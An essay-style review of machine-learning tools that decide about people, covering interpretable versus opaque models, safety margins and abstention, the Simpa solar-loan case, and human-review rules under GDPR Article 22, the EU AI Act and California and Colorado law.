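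*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares an opaque model, which reached an AUC of 0.917, with a readable one, which adds up a separate curve for each fact and reached 0.900. The researchers also built predictors solely from explanations of the opaque model, and the one built from SHAP, the best-known explanation method, reached 0.895. They conclude that a user can keep the opaque model's accuracy and still learn nearly everything the readable one would have shown. This is decent evidence that explanations can be faithful on average, but it doesn't resolve Varshney and Alemzadeh's worry about unusual cases.

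The gap between simple and complex models varies a lot between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of true cases found. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored only 0.224 and XGBoost scored 0.638. The paper's own model, a neural network designed to be interpretable, beat XGBoost or came within 0.02 of it on six of the seven datasets, though a loan officer may find it harder to read than a points table.

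Other comparisons mostly find that readable models are only slightly less accurate than opaque ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 classification tasks from drug research, where opaque models were more accurate, but by a limited margin. It also describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off, though people did not find the readable models inherently easier to explain. *Transparent AI* (2025) predicts larger gaps in accuracy where the data have very many dimensions or the patterns are subtle.

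The extra error from using readable rules can also be concentrated in certain cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tests a tool for allocating kidneys from deceased donors, which uses readable rules and defers the cases they can't resolve. On 21,574 kidneys, the rules were essentially as accurate as XGBoost where the tool's certainty was higher. Most of the extra error came from a less certain group of cases that were hard for XGBoost too. An average gap of a few points may therefore come from a minority of hard cases, which staff could examine separately.

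The number of readable methods available to developers has grown a lot since 2016. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tests 16 of them on 216 datasets and finds that models designed to be especially sparse take significantly longer to train. The extra time matters little for a bail or credit tool, which developers train occasionally and courts or banks use for years. Before using an opaque model on the ordinary records that banks, courts and employers hold, a developer should at least have to show that it is clearly better than a readable one.

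### Reserves against the wrong population

A builder who uses a safety factor of two designs a bridge to carry twice the heaviest load expected. For machine learning, Varshney and Alemzadeh propose a reserve against uncertainty about the population. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever is unknown, such as which of several populations the tool will meet. Let $R(h,\theta)$ be the risk of model $h$ if $\theta$ is the truth, and $R^*(\theta)$ the lowest risk that any model could achieve if its developers had known $\theta$ in advance. The difference between these is the regret. The developer chooses the model whose largest regret is smallest:

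$$\min_h\ \max_\theta\ \big(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\big)$$

Suppose a lender has two models and is opening branches in a new region. Customers there may resemble its existing ones (population 1) or be quite different (population 2).

| | Error in population 1 | Error in population 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 30% | 18 points |
| Model B | 8% | 15% | 3 points |
| Best achievable | 5% | 12% | |

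Model A has no regret in population 1, because no model could do better there, but its regret in population 2 is 30 − 12 = 18 points. Model B's regret is 3 points in both. The lender should therefore choose B, even though A looks better on the lender's existing customers. Varshney and Alemzadeh also give a version that uses the ratio $R(h,\theta)/R^*(\theta)$, as a safety factor does. The worst ratios here are 2.5 for A and 1.6 for B, so B is again the better choice.

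A developer who minimised expected error might disagree. With a probability $p$ that the region is population 1, A has the lower expected error if

$$5p+30(1-p) < 8p+15(1-p),$$

which means $p$ must be above 5/6, or about 83%. If the developer is 90% sure that the new customers resemble the old ones, A has an expected error of 7.5% and B 8.7%. The case for B then depends on distrusting the 90%, or on caring much more about a bad failure than a slightly higher average. Both seem reasonable when the failure would fall on a whole town of loan applicants.

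The method only protects against populations that someone thought to include. Hansson explains that engineers also use safety factors to cover failure mechanisms they don't know about and their own mistakes. A bridge with twice the necessary strength has some protection against these, whatever they turn out to be. Model B performs well in two imagined populations, but this doesn't show how it would perform in a third. Adding more extreme populations has a drawback, because the worst of them will then determine the choice of model. Researchers have developed similar training methods, usually called distributionally robust optimisation, but someone still has to specify the range of populations.

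Varshney and Alemzadeh propose a second reserve, which limits how much more harm a tool may do to members of one group than to others. If $L$ now measures harm to a person, the limit is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[L\mid \text{protected group}]}{\mathbb{E}[L\mid \text{everyone else}]}\ \le\ \frac{5}{4}$$

If the expected harm is €200 per person outside the protected group, it may be at most €250 per person inside it. The formula has to compare harm per person, as it does here. Varshney and Alemzadeh's printed version adds up harm across each group, so a tool could exceed this limit for members of a small minority and still pass, because the group's total harm would be small.

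The figure of 5/4 is the inverse of the ratio in the American "four-fifths rule" for hiring, under which a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The two limits aren't equivalent. An employer that accepts 75% of men and 60% of women just meets the four-fifths rule. But if rejection is the harm, women suffer it at a rate of 40% and men at 25%, a ratio of 1.6, which exceeds 5/4. Lawyers and engineers who both quote "80%" may therefore be asking for quite different things, even if they agree on the harder question of which kind of fairness matters.

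### Solar loans in Uttar Pradesh

Varshney and Alemzadeh's second case about decisions on people is a lending project in rural India. Simpa Networks, a social enterprise, supplied solar panels to households in villages with severe power cuts. Customers made a small down payment and then bought days of electricity by phone until they had paid off the panel, usually over two or three years. Simpa repossessed panels from customers who stopped paying for a long time. A volunteer team that included Varshney built Simpa a model to predict from the application form who would keep paying.

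*Predictive Modeling of Customer Repayment for Sustainable Pay-As-You-Go Solar Power*, by Gerard, Varshney and colleagues, describes a project that faced many of the earlier problems at once. Few customers had finished paying, so the team used the number of payments in a customer's first 180 days as a proxy. The data included only applicants Simpa had approved. The team chose logistic regression partly so that Simpa could understand the result. They trained the model on 2,456 customers and tested it on 1,903 who had joined later.

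| AUC | Held-out customers from the training period | Later customers |
|---|---|---|
| Simpa's existing score | 0.546 | 0.477 |
| Model using the form only | 0.722 | 0.563 |
| Model using the form, branch and loan terms | 0.699 | 0.628 |

The form-only model looked best until the team tried it on later customers, where it was only a little better than guessing. Simpa was expanding into new markets, and the people applying had changed. As in the example of Models A and B, the form-only model was the worse choice for these later customers even though it was more accurate on the old data.

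The result also shows a limit of interpretability. Anyone could read this model's coefficients, and its AUC still fell by 0.16. Reading a model helps when a pattern looks wrong to someone who knows the business, as the acquisition contracts did at IBM. But a reader who saw "spoken languages" or "arable land" on a list of useful facts could not tell from the list that either would predict less well next year. Gerard and colleagues recommended retraining the model about once a month.

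Varshney and Alemzadeh use the project mainly to ask whose loss the model should minimise. Applicants want approval whether or not the form suggests they can pay, so even a correct refusal is a loss to them. The lender wants to approve only those who will pay, and standard training minimises the lender's loss. Society also wants the lender not to disadvantage people because of religion, caste or gender.

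These interests conflicted over surnames. In that part of India, a surname strongly indicates religion and caste. Including it made the model a couple of percentage points more accurate and the decisions less fair. Even without surnames, other facts on the form could reveal some of the same information, so Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend a safety margin on the difference in accuracy between groups. To check that margin, the lender has to know who belongs to which group, so it has to keep surnames for testing even though the model doesn't use them. The published paper doesn't mention surnames, but it lists gender among the strongest predictors, with men less likely to be good customers. The model therefore used one of the characteristics that Varshney and Alemzadeh want to protect.

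Gerard and colleagues report that Simpa could have cut its share of bad customers from 18% to 12.5%, a reduction of almost a third, by accepting only the 70% with the best scores. Out of 1,000 such customers, 180 would be bad, with about 88 of them among the 700 accepted and about 92 among the 300 refused. The other 208 people refused, more than two-thirds of that group, would have kept up their payments, and many would have gone back to kerosene lamps and candles. A loss function written for the lender does not include this harm to the people refused.

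Gerard and colleagues planned to build the model into Simpa's operations. DataKind's *Simpa Networks* describes the company's later steps, including a mobile app that collects better application data.

### Declining to predict

A machine-learning tool can be designed to give no prediction for a doubtful case and pass it to a person. This is called the reject option, or abstention. It is the equivalent of what engineers call safe fail, as when a fuse cuts the current in a failed circuit or a dead man's switch stops a train if the driver collapses. The reject option suits decisions about loans and parole better than driving, where there may be no time for anyone to take over.

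Doubtful cases are hard to identify. The usual method is for the model to abstain near the decision boundary, the line between people it would flag and those it wouldn't. This works when the data include many similar people. If about half of them had the outcome, a probability near 50% describes the group accurately, and the facts aren't enough to decide the case.

Where data are sparse, distance from the boundary means very little. Take a simplified, invented version of the IBM model that predicts resignation from the number of years $t$ since an employee's last promotion:

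$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.5t-3)}}$$

Suppose the company fitted this formula to employees with up to eight years since a promotion. At six years the formula gives 50%, so the tool abstains, although the training data may contain hundreds of such people. The Australian employee, at 17 years, is far from that boundary. The formula gives 99.6%, so the tool reports near certainty about someone unlike anyone in the training data. That figure comes entirely from extending the curve past eight years, and people who have stayed 17 years without promotion may be content and hardly ever leave. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore recommend sending rare combinations of facts to a person, whatever probability the model gives. This requires a separate check of how many similar cases the training data contain.

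Researchers have studied abstention widely since then, under names such as selective classification and learning to defer, and the kidney tool has deferral built in. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, ask who bears the cost. Their analysis assumes a tool that abstains when the entropy of its prediction,

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

exceeds a chosen limit. Entropy is 1 at a probability of 50% and falls to 0 at either extreme, so this is a version of the boundary method. For the Australian employee it would be about 0.04, and no sensible limit would catch the case.

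When a lending model abstains because a prediction is too uncertain, the application goes to manual review. Applicants from groups with thin or patchy credit histories tend to get more uncertain predictions, so a neutral-looking limit on uncertainty sends more of them to review. They wait longer, and their result depends more on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, which is unlawful unless the lender can show that abstaining is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Abstention can also reduce accuracy for the groups for which the model is already least accurate.

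Critics also dispute the assumption that an unaided person will do better on the doubtful cases. In lending and sentencing, the outcome is still in the future, and the person has no better access to it than the model does. Meehl's followers would agree, except when the reviewer learns something that isn't on the form, for instance by phoning the applicant. So passing doubtful cases to a person, known as "safe fail", is probably only safe if the organisation gives reviewers the time and authority to find out more.

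Sargeant and colleagues prefer "selective friction", in which the tool always shows its prediction but adds a yellow flag when the prediction is uncertain. Everyone goes through the same process and no information is lost. They think this is easier to defend in law, but admit that nobody knows whether it improves decisions. A loan officer may ignore the flag or treat it as a reason to refuse someone the model would have accepted. Their argument is legal and relies on hypothetical cases, so it shows how abstention could harm particular groups but not how often it does.

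### Audits, open data and the organisation around the model

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the machine, such as training, warnings and audits. For machine learning, Varshney and Alemzadeh add well-designed software, which can guide non-specialists away from mistakes in assembling training data or setting up tests, and openness, which lets outsiders look for hazards. Publishing the code isn't enough because a model's behaviour also depends on its data. But opening the data risks disclosing people's private records, which Varshney counts as a safety problem.

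Public bodies have since created algorithm registers, which describe the tools they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses these registers to map the procedures and institutions around each tool as well as its software. That wider focus comes from system safety, a branch of engineering associated with Nancy Leveson. Her followers think Varshney and Alemzadeh's approach has the wrong starting point.

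*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's principle that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to an accident if conditions around it are bad enough. Dobbe gives the example of a tool that predicts crime. Even if developers remove bias from its output, police who still patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily will make more arrests there. Those arrests become the data for the next version, creating a feedback loop that developers cannot break by changing the model alone.

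Dobbe also discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe argues that the designers should have modelled how a wrong classification would affect a family's finances and health. They would then have seen that the whole process needed constraints, such as a proper way to dispute an accusation, which a better reject option in the software would not have provided.

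*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws similar lessons from industrial disasters. In one of its examples, risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank. The bank removed this warning by changing the model's assumptions, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen.

Kroll and colleagues are particularly critical of putting a person in the loop as a safeguard. When an Uber test car killed someone in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim. Kroll and colleagues expect a nurse who fails to catch a chatbot's bad advice to be blamed in the same way. Passing doubtful cases to a person can therefore protect the vendor more than the patient. They also describe model-focused audits and documentation as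 rituals that nobody has shown to make anyone safer. In 2016, Varshney drew a related distinction between nominal safety (meeting the rules) and substantive safety (how the system performs over the long term), but left it for future work.

The two views differ partly in emphasis. Varshney and Alemzadeh call the tools components of larger socio-technical systems, and Kroll and colleagues don't dismiss technical improvements. The evidence for the organisational view is also limited, because it comes largely from disasters examined afterwards. Many organisations rush their work and discourage bad news without a catastrophe, so case histories of disasters can't show how much those habits raise the risk. The Dutch and Silicon Valley Bank cases do show that an organisation can defeat safeguards built into a model or fail to provide the safeguards that people need.

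Engineers have started to adapt Leveson's methods to AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) develops a hazard analysis that covers the people and institutions involved as well as the model. It also identifies a difficulty for the whole engineering approach, which is that people agree less about which outcomes of an AI system are unacceptable than they do about aeroplane crashes. Simpa, its applicants and the wider public would each judge differently how bad it is to refuse a household that might have paid, and an engineer can't set a safety margin until someone has decided whose judgement to use.

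## The case for keeping the decision with a person and giving rights to those affected

Data-protection lawyers, trade unions and civil-liberties groups see the question of whose judgement should count as a question of who has power over whom. They want a person to be accountable for each serious decision, consider facts that forms don't record and give reasons, and they want the people affected to be able to object.

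The case for keeping the decision with a person is older than machine learning. A French law of 1978 barred judges from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile, and barred officials and companies from relying on such a profile alone. In 1992, while drafting the EU's first data-protection directive, the European Commission argued, as people still do, that a person may give a computer's output too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate responsibility.

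### Why a person should decide

Suppose a warehouse company uses software to score its pickers, the staff who collect goods for orders, from 0 to 100 on speed and attendance. The software recommends dismissing anyone who scores below 40. One picker scores 31. Her manager looks at the score for thirty seconds, checks no other records and signs the dismissal letter. Two months earlier the company had moved her to heavy goods, which everyone picks more slowly, but the software has no field for that.

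Nobody here has to defend the decision, because the manager can blame the software, the vendor can say the manager signed off on it, and the company can say it followed its procedure. If a named person had to make the decision, a tribunal could question that person and the company could discipline them for deciding carelessly.

The need for accountability doesn't by itself show that a person must make every decision. A law could make the company liable for whatever its software does, as product-safety law does for the maker of a faulty kettle. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) partly takes this approach. Under it, using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim, and a tool's developer and its user generally cannot use contracts to shift liability for their own discrimination onto each other. Naming a person can also misplace blame. The anthropologist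 Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for someone who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The safety driver of the Uber test car may have been one.

Meehl's reply about the broken leg is an objection to the argument from unrecorded facts. He said that experts who overrule a formula on special grounds are usually right no more than half the time, but he was discussing their hunches. The picker knows that she was on heavy goods, and the company can check this against the rota in a minute. A right to be heard brings in such checkable evidence from the person most likely to have it, without requiring anyone to trust the manager's intuition. I think Meehl's evidence is therefore much weaker against this right than against a general licence to overrule scores.

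The dignity argument would apply even if the software never made a mistake. The software scores the picker by comparing her with past workers who had similar records, and the company then treats her as one more case. Giving her reasons and listening to her reply treats her as someone who can explain and change what she does. People who hold this view think the company owes her that even if its decision stays the same.

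Critics can reply that requiring a human decision may harm other people more than it helps them. Suppose a lending tool wrongly refuses 80 of 800 good applicants, and loan officers working without it would refuse 120. Requiring the officers to decide would then deny loans to 40 more good applicants. If the tool decides first and 30 of the 80 win on appeal, only 50 good applicants go without a loan, and anyone refused can still get a hearing. Whether reviewers would catch that many mistakes is an empirical question. But the example shows that people can have a right to object without a rule that a person must decide, and several recent laws have moved in that direction.

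### Article 22 and the Court of Justice

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, generally bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

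Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and most disputes are about what that word means. European data-protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a company can't avoid the article by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 of the GDPR to companies that only supply scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her roughly how its scoring worked, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation, and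 the lender couldn't have given one because it didn't know how the score was calculated. The same score can therefore count as a decision at one bank but not at another, depending on how much each relies on it.

In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that she could demand an intelligible account of how her data had actually been used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, but it may be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. The bank that put a borrower's chance of default at 27%, for instance, might tell her that with €3,000 less debt she would have been below its 20% threshold. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which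 then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Notice of Modifications to Proposed Text* (2025) lists the ruling among the materials added to the file for that state's rules.

The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act but did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a separate bill that would rewrite the article as a list of circumstances in which companies may automate decisions. The bill would also let a company call automation necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

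Britain has already gone further in relaxing its restrictions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. Companies may generally make such decisions as long as they tell the people affected, hear their objections and provide human intervention on request. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions using sensitive data, such as health records.

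### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates a tool according to its purpose, regardless of how much work a person does alongside it. Its list of high-risk uses includes sifting job applications, promoting and dismissing workers, scoring borrowers, deciding on public benefits and assessing the risk that someone will reoffend. A tool on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but this exemption never covers tools that profile people, which nearly every tool that scores individuals does.

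Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design these tools so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret the output and override it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the organisation using the tool to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to decide each case or specifies how long that should take. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision.

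According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that have their own EU safety rules.

### California: has the tool replaced the person?

California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 and cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The rules define "substantially replaces" as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* also included tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision, which would have covered many scores that staff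 use as advice.

Whether the rules apply depends on what counts as human involvement. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) sets out the three-part test. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the power to depart from it if that analysis supports a different decision. If the reviewer meets all three requirements, the decision is exempt from the rules; otherwise, the rules apply.

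Where the rules apply, the company must tell people in advance how it uses the tool and, if they ask afterwards, explain how the tool processed their data and what part its output played in the decision. It must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. Some hiring and admissions tools are exempt from this last duty if they assess only the ability to perform and don't unlawfully discriminate. Companies with annual revenue below about $28 million are mostly exempt from the rules, unless they handle data on at least 100,000 consumers or households or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data.

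California has a separate law, Senate Bill 947, for workers who face discipline or dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information. The bill, sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions, comes closer than the privacy rules to the old principle that a person must decide.

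### Colorado: has the tool influenced the person?

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which also applies from 1 January 2027, covers tools that "materially influence" a decision. This means the tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. The law may therefore apply even when a person does most of the work. It has no minimum company size. It covers jobs, housing, loans, education and public benefits, but not bail, and it largely exempts hospitals.

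The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two tests for when a factor is trivial. The trifling-factor test exempts an output only if its impact was trifling or incidental, so an output can be covered even if other facts mattered more. The substantial-factor test can exempt an output if independent information played a significantly larger role.

Under both tests, the Department presumes that a score materially influenced a decision if the score is about the individual, the decision-maker saw it before deciding and the decision agrees with it. An employer could rebut this under the trifling-factor test by showing that the manager recorded a judgement before seeing the score. Under the substantial-factor test, it could show that a manager with enough authority and knowledge reviewed substantial other information, and that the outcome was consistent with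 that information. According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the Department chose the substantial-factor test in its interim draft of 6 October.

A company covered by the law must give notice before using the tool. Within thirty days of an adverse decision, it must explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The person can then ask the company to correct false data, but not the score itself, and can request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained and have the power to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the tool's output.

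The August draft of the detailed rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), adds requirements for the review. The reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The company may not use an automated decision tool to help with the review, and it must send a reasoned answer within 45 days. The draft also treats a company as breaking the law if it cannot accurately explain the main reasons behind an adverse outcome, which would make an opaque model a legal risk as well as an engineering one.

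Two examples in the draft show how much "human review" can vary. In one, a landlord's tool recommends against renewing a lease because of past violations, but investigators had cleared the tenant of some of them. The tool never had that information, so checking the software would not help, and the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence. In the other, a shop's tool refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer only has to confirm that the tool worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off, and does not consider whether the cut-off made sense for her.

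The law replaces a 2024 Colorado statute that never took effect. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the president attacked the earlier statute in an order, and an AI developer sued to overturn it with support from the US Justice Department. The developer was xAI, and the case could delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave the start date as 1 January, which is also the attorney general's deadline for adopting final rules.

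### A thirty-second signature under each law

The legal status of the picker's dismissal varies from place to place, and it would still vary if her manager had spent twenty minutes on her shift records, with full authority to keep her, before agreeing with the score.

| Law | Thirty seconds with the score | Twenty minutes with her records |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably prohibited | Outside the article |
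| UK law | Generally allowed, but she can contest it before a person | Outside the rules |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Oversight duties apply, and she can ask for an explanation | Much the same |
| California privacy rules | Covered | Not covered |
| California SB 947 | Unlawful | Probably lawful |
| Colorado, trifling-factor test | Covered | Probably covered |
| Colorado, substantial-factor test | Covered | Probably not covered |

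The manager's thirty-second signature fails California's test because he analysed nothing, even if he understood the score and had the power to ignore it. The result under the GDPR is less certain. A European court would probably ask how often the company's managers depart from the software's recommendations. If they did so in a quarter of cases, the company could argue that its managers, not the software, make the decisions, even though the manager did not review this picker's case.

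In the careful version, the outcome depends heavily on what the manager found. If the shift records showed the move to heavy goods, the company would struggle to prove that dismissing her was consistent with those records, so Colorado's presumption might stand even under the substantial-factor test.

Most of these tests also don't cover the tool's influence over whom a manager examines. If the software flags 20 of 500 pickers, and a manager studies those 20 carefully and dismisses 12, a person has considered every dismissal. But other pickers may have equally poor records that nobody opened. The software's flags determined who was at risk, however carefully the manager reviewed each file.

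### Objections from business

Businesses mainly object that these laws are costly and their terms vague. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) complained that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's and could disrupt routine operations. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and possible penalties. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups raised concerns about conflicts with existing laws at Colorado's October hearing.

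Crenshaw's strongest complaint is that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". It applies even when a manager reaches the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds. In the earlier example, where an expert and an equation agreed on 800 of 1,000 predictions, the presumption would cover all 800 if the expert had seen the equation's answers first. As both become more accurate, they agree more often and the presumption covers more decisions.

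That describes the presumption fairly, but the alternative is worse for the person affected. She can't know what the manager was thinking, while the company can keep records of it. It could have managers write down a judgement from the file before they see the score, which would be good evidence under either Colorado test. The drawback is that managers would then have to read every file, which the company may have bought the software to avoid.

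Crenshaw also wants at least twelve months to comply and points out that Colorado has published no quantitative estimate of the cost. Both points seem reasonable for rules that may become final only weeks before they apply. The attorney general's office has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but that promise doesn't bind it later. Crenshaw is less convincing on human review, because he says the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. It also requires that person to consider primary evidence, understand the tool's limits and not default to its output.

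Another dispute is whether companies should have to name the source of each piece of data. Crenshaw would let them disclose only categories, such as "public records", arguing that tracing every supplier is hard. That is probably true, but someone whose file contains another person's eviction needs to know which data broker to write to.

### Loopholes and the nominal reviewer

Advocates think the same rules are too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told Colorado's hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. Colorado had already weakened its protections in 2026, when it dropped the earlier statute's requirements for impact assessments and for reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination.

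The most serious loophole is human review that is mostly nominal. The National Law Review explains that a Californian organisation with enough human involvement avoids the duties on automated decisions entirely. The three-part test is demanding, and the picker's manager would fail it. But the company itself judges, at least at first, whether its managers pass. If it wrongly decides they do, it sends no notice, and the picker may never learn there was anything to challenge.

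The ICO's findings on British hiring tools suggest that companies often get this wrong. Colorado's presumption partly addresses the problem by making the company prove that its manager acted independently, but someone still has to bring the case.

In the EU, people can sue under the GDPR, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for breaching Article 22. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law in the financial year it takes effect, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

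## The case against deciding about people by predicting their future

Even when a regulator vigorously enforces a right to human review, a company or a court can still decide about people by forecasting what they will do. Wang and colleagues, of Princeton and Microsoft Research, object to basing decisions on such forecasts. They call the practice predictive optimization, list seven flaws in it, and consider any use of it "illegitimate by default unless the developer justifies how it avoids these flaws".

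### What counts as predictive optimization

The argument applies to software that meets three conditions: it uses machine learning, it predicts a future outcome, and someone uses its prediction about a person to decide about that person. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with college admissions. A model that predicts each applicant's first-year grades, so that the college can admit those with the highest predicted grades, meets all three conditions. A college that admits everyone above a certain test score uses no machine learning. A model that copies admissions officers' past decisions doesn't predict the future, and one that ranks high schools by how well their pupils later do isn't used to decide about individuals.

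The definition's boundaries are blurry, and the argument is weaker where a score is only one of several things that staff consider. General-purpose language models that compare CVs fall outside the definition because nobody has trained them to predict how applicants will turn out.

### The seven flaws

Wang and colleagues searched 387 newspaper articles, machine-learning papers, data-science contests and reports, and found 47 possible applications. They examined eight that were still in use, had serious consequences and were documented well enough to assess. Five of these are COMPAS, the Allegheny tool, HireVue, Upstart and ImpactPro. The other three predict which students will drop out (Navigate), which Facebook users are at risk of suicide, and which life-insurance applicants will die or let their policies lapse (Velogica).

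Developers of such tools usually promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Each flaw weakens at least one of these promises.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Promise it mainly weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction versus intervention | A correct forecast doesn't show which action would help | Accuracy, as a guide to decisions |
| Mismatched target | The recorded outcome differs from what the decision-maker cares about | Accuracy and fairness |
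| Distribution shift | The tool scores people unlike those it was trained on | Accuracy |
| Limits to prediction | Records reveal too little about how a life will go | Accuracy |
| Unequal performance | Some groups suffer more errors, for reasons outside the model | Fairness |
| Lack of contestability | Proper appeals need staff and time | Efficiency |
| Strategic behaviour | People change what the tool measures without changing what matters | Accuracy |

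Wang and colleagues argue that these flaws come from the ordinary steps of building and using a predictive tool, so better engineering won't remove them. A developer can often fix one only by giving up something that made the tool attractive. To find out which students would benefit from counselling, for example, a college would have to run an experiment and perhaps follow students for years. It would then lose the advantage of a cheap tool built from existing records.

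Wang and colleagues argue that these flaws make the tools illegitimate, because a tool must at least deliver what its developers promised when the public accepted it. This argument doesn't rely on a full theory of legitimate power. If such tools regularly fail to deliver, developers should have to show that a new one will, rather than leaving critics to prove harm case by case. Wang and colleagues offer 27 questions for developers to answer. They soften the wording in the 2024 journal version, where predictive optimization "fail[s] on its own terms", but still put the burden of evidence on developers.

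Critics of these predictions don't demand the same justification for every use. A travel agency needs little justification for predicting who might want a holiday. Critics set a higher standard when the decision-maker is a government, when the consequences are severe, when the decision imposes a burden such as detention, and when people cannot go elsewhere.

The evidence for the seven flaws is uneven. Wang and colleagues looked for them in eight tools, and they mark 22 of the 56 combinations of tool and flaw as having concrete evidence. The other 34, including all seven for Velogica, rest on partial evidence, such as studies of similar tools or the researchers' own reasoning. They blame the lack of concrete evidence mostly on companies' secrecy, which is plausible. But they also picked the seven criticisms, from over 100 papers on the shortcomings of such tools, because those criticisms challenged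 developers' claims, according to a summary for general readers, *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*. A search like that was likely to find problems almost everywhere. This is good evidence that the flaws are common, but it doesn't measure how much damage each one does.

### Gaming the score

People who know they will be judged by a score have a reason to raise it, whether or not they change what it is supposed to measure. Job applicants copy keywords from the advertisement into their CVs. Borrowers take out store cards they don't need because this can improve a credit score without making them any better at repaying.

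Wang and colleagues' example of a tool that failed partly for this reason is a proposed score for allocating kidneys in the US. It ranked patients by life years from transplant (LYFT), which *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* defines as

$$\text{LYFT} = \text{expected survival with a transplant} - \text{expected survival without one}$$

Suppose a woman has an inherited disease that will eventually destroy her kidneys. A transplant might add 15 years to her life if they fail at 40, but seven if she looks after herself and they last until 60. LYFT gives priority to patients who are expected to gain more years from a transplant, so looking after herself would move her down the list.

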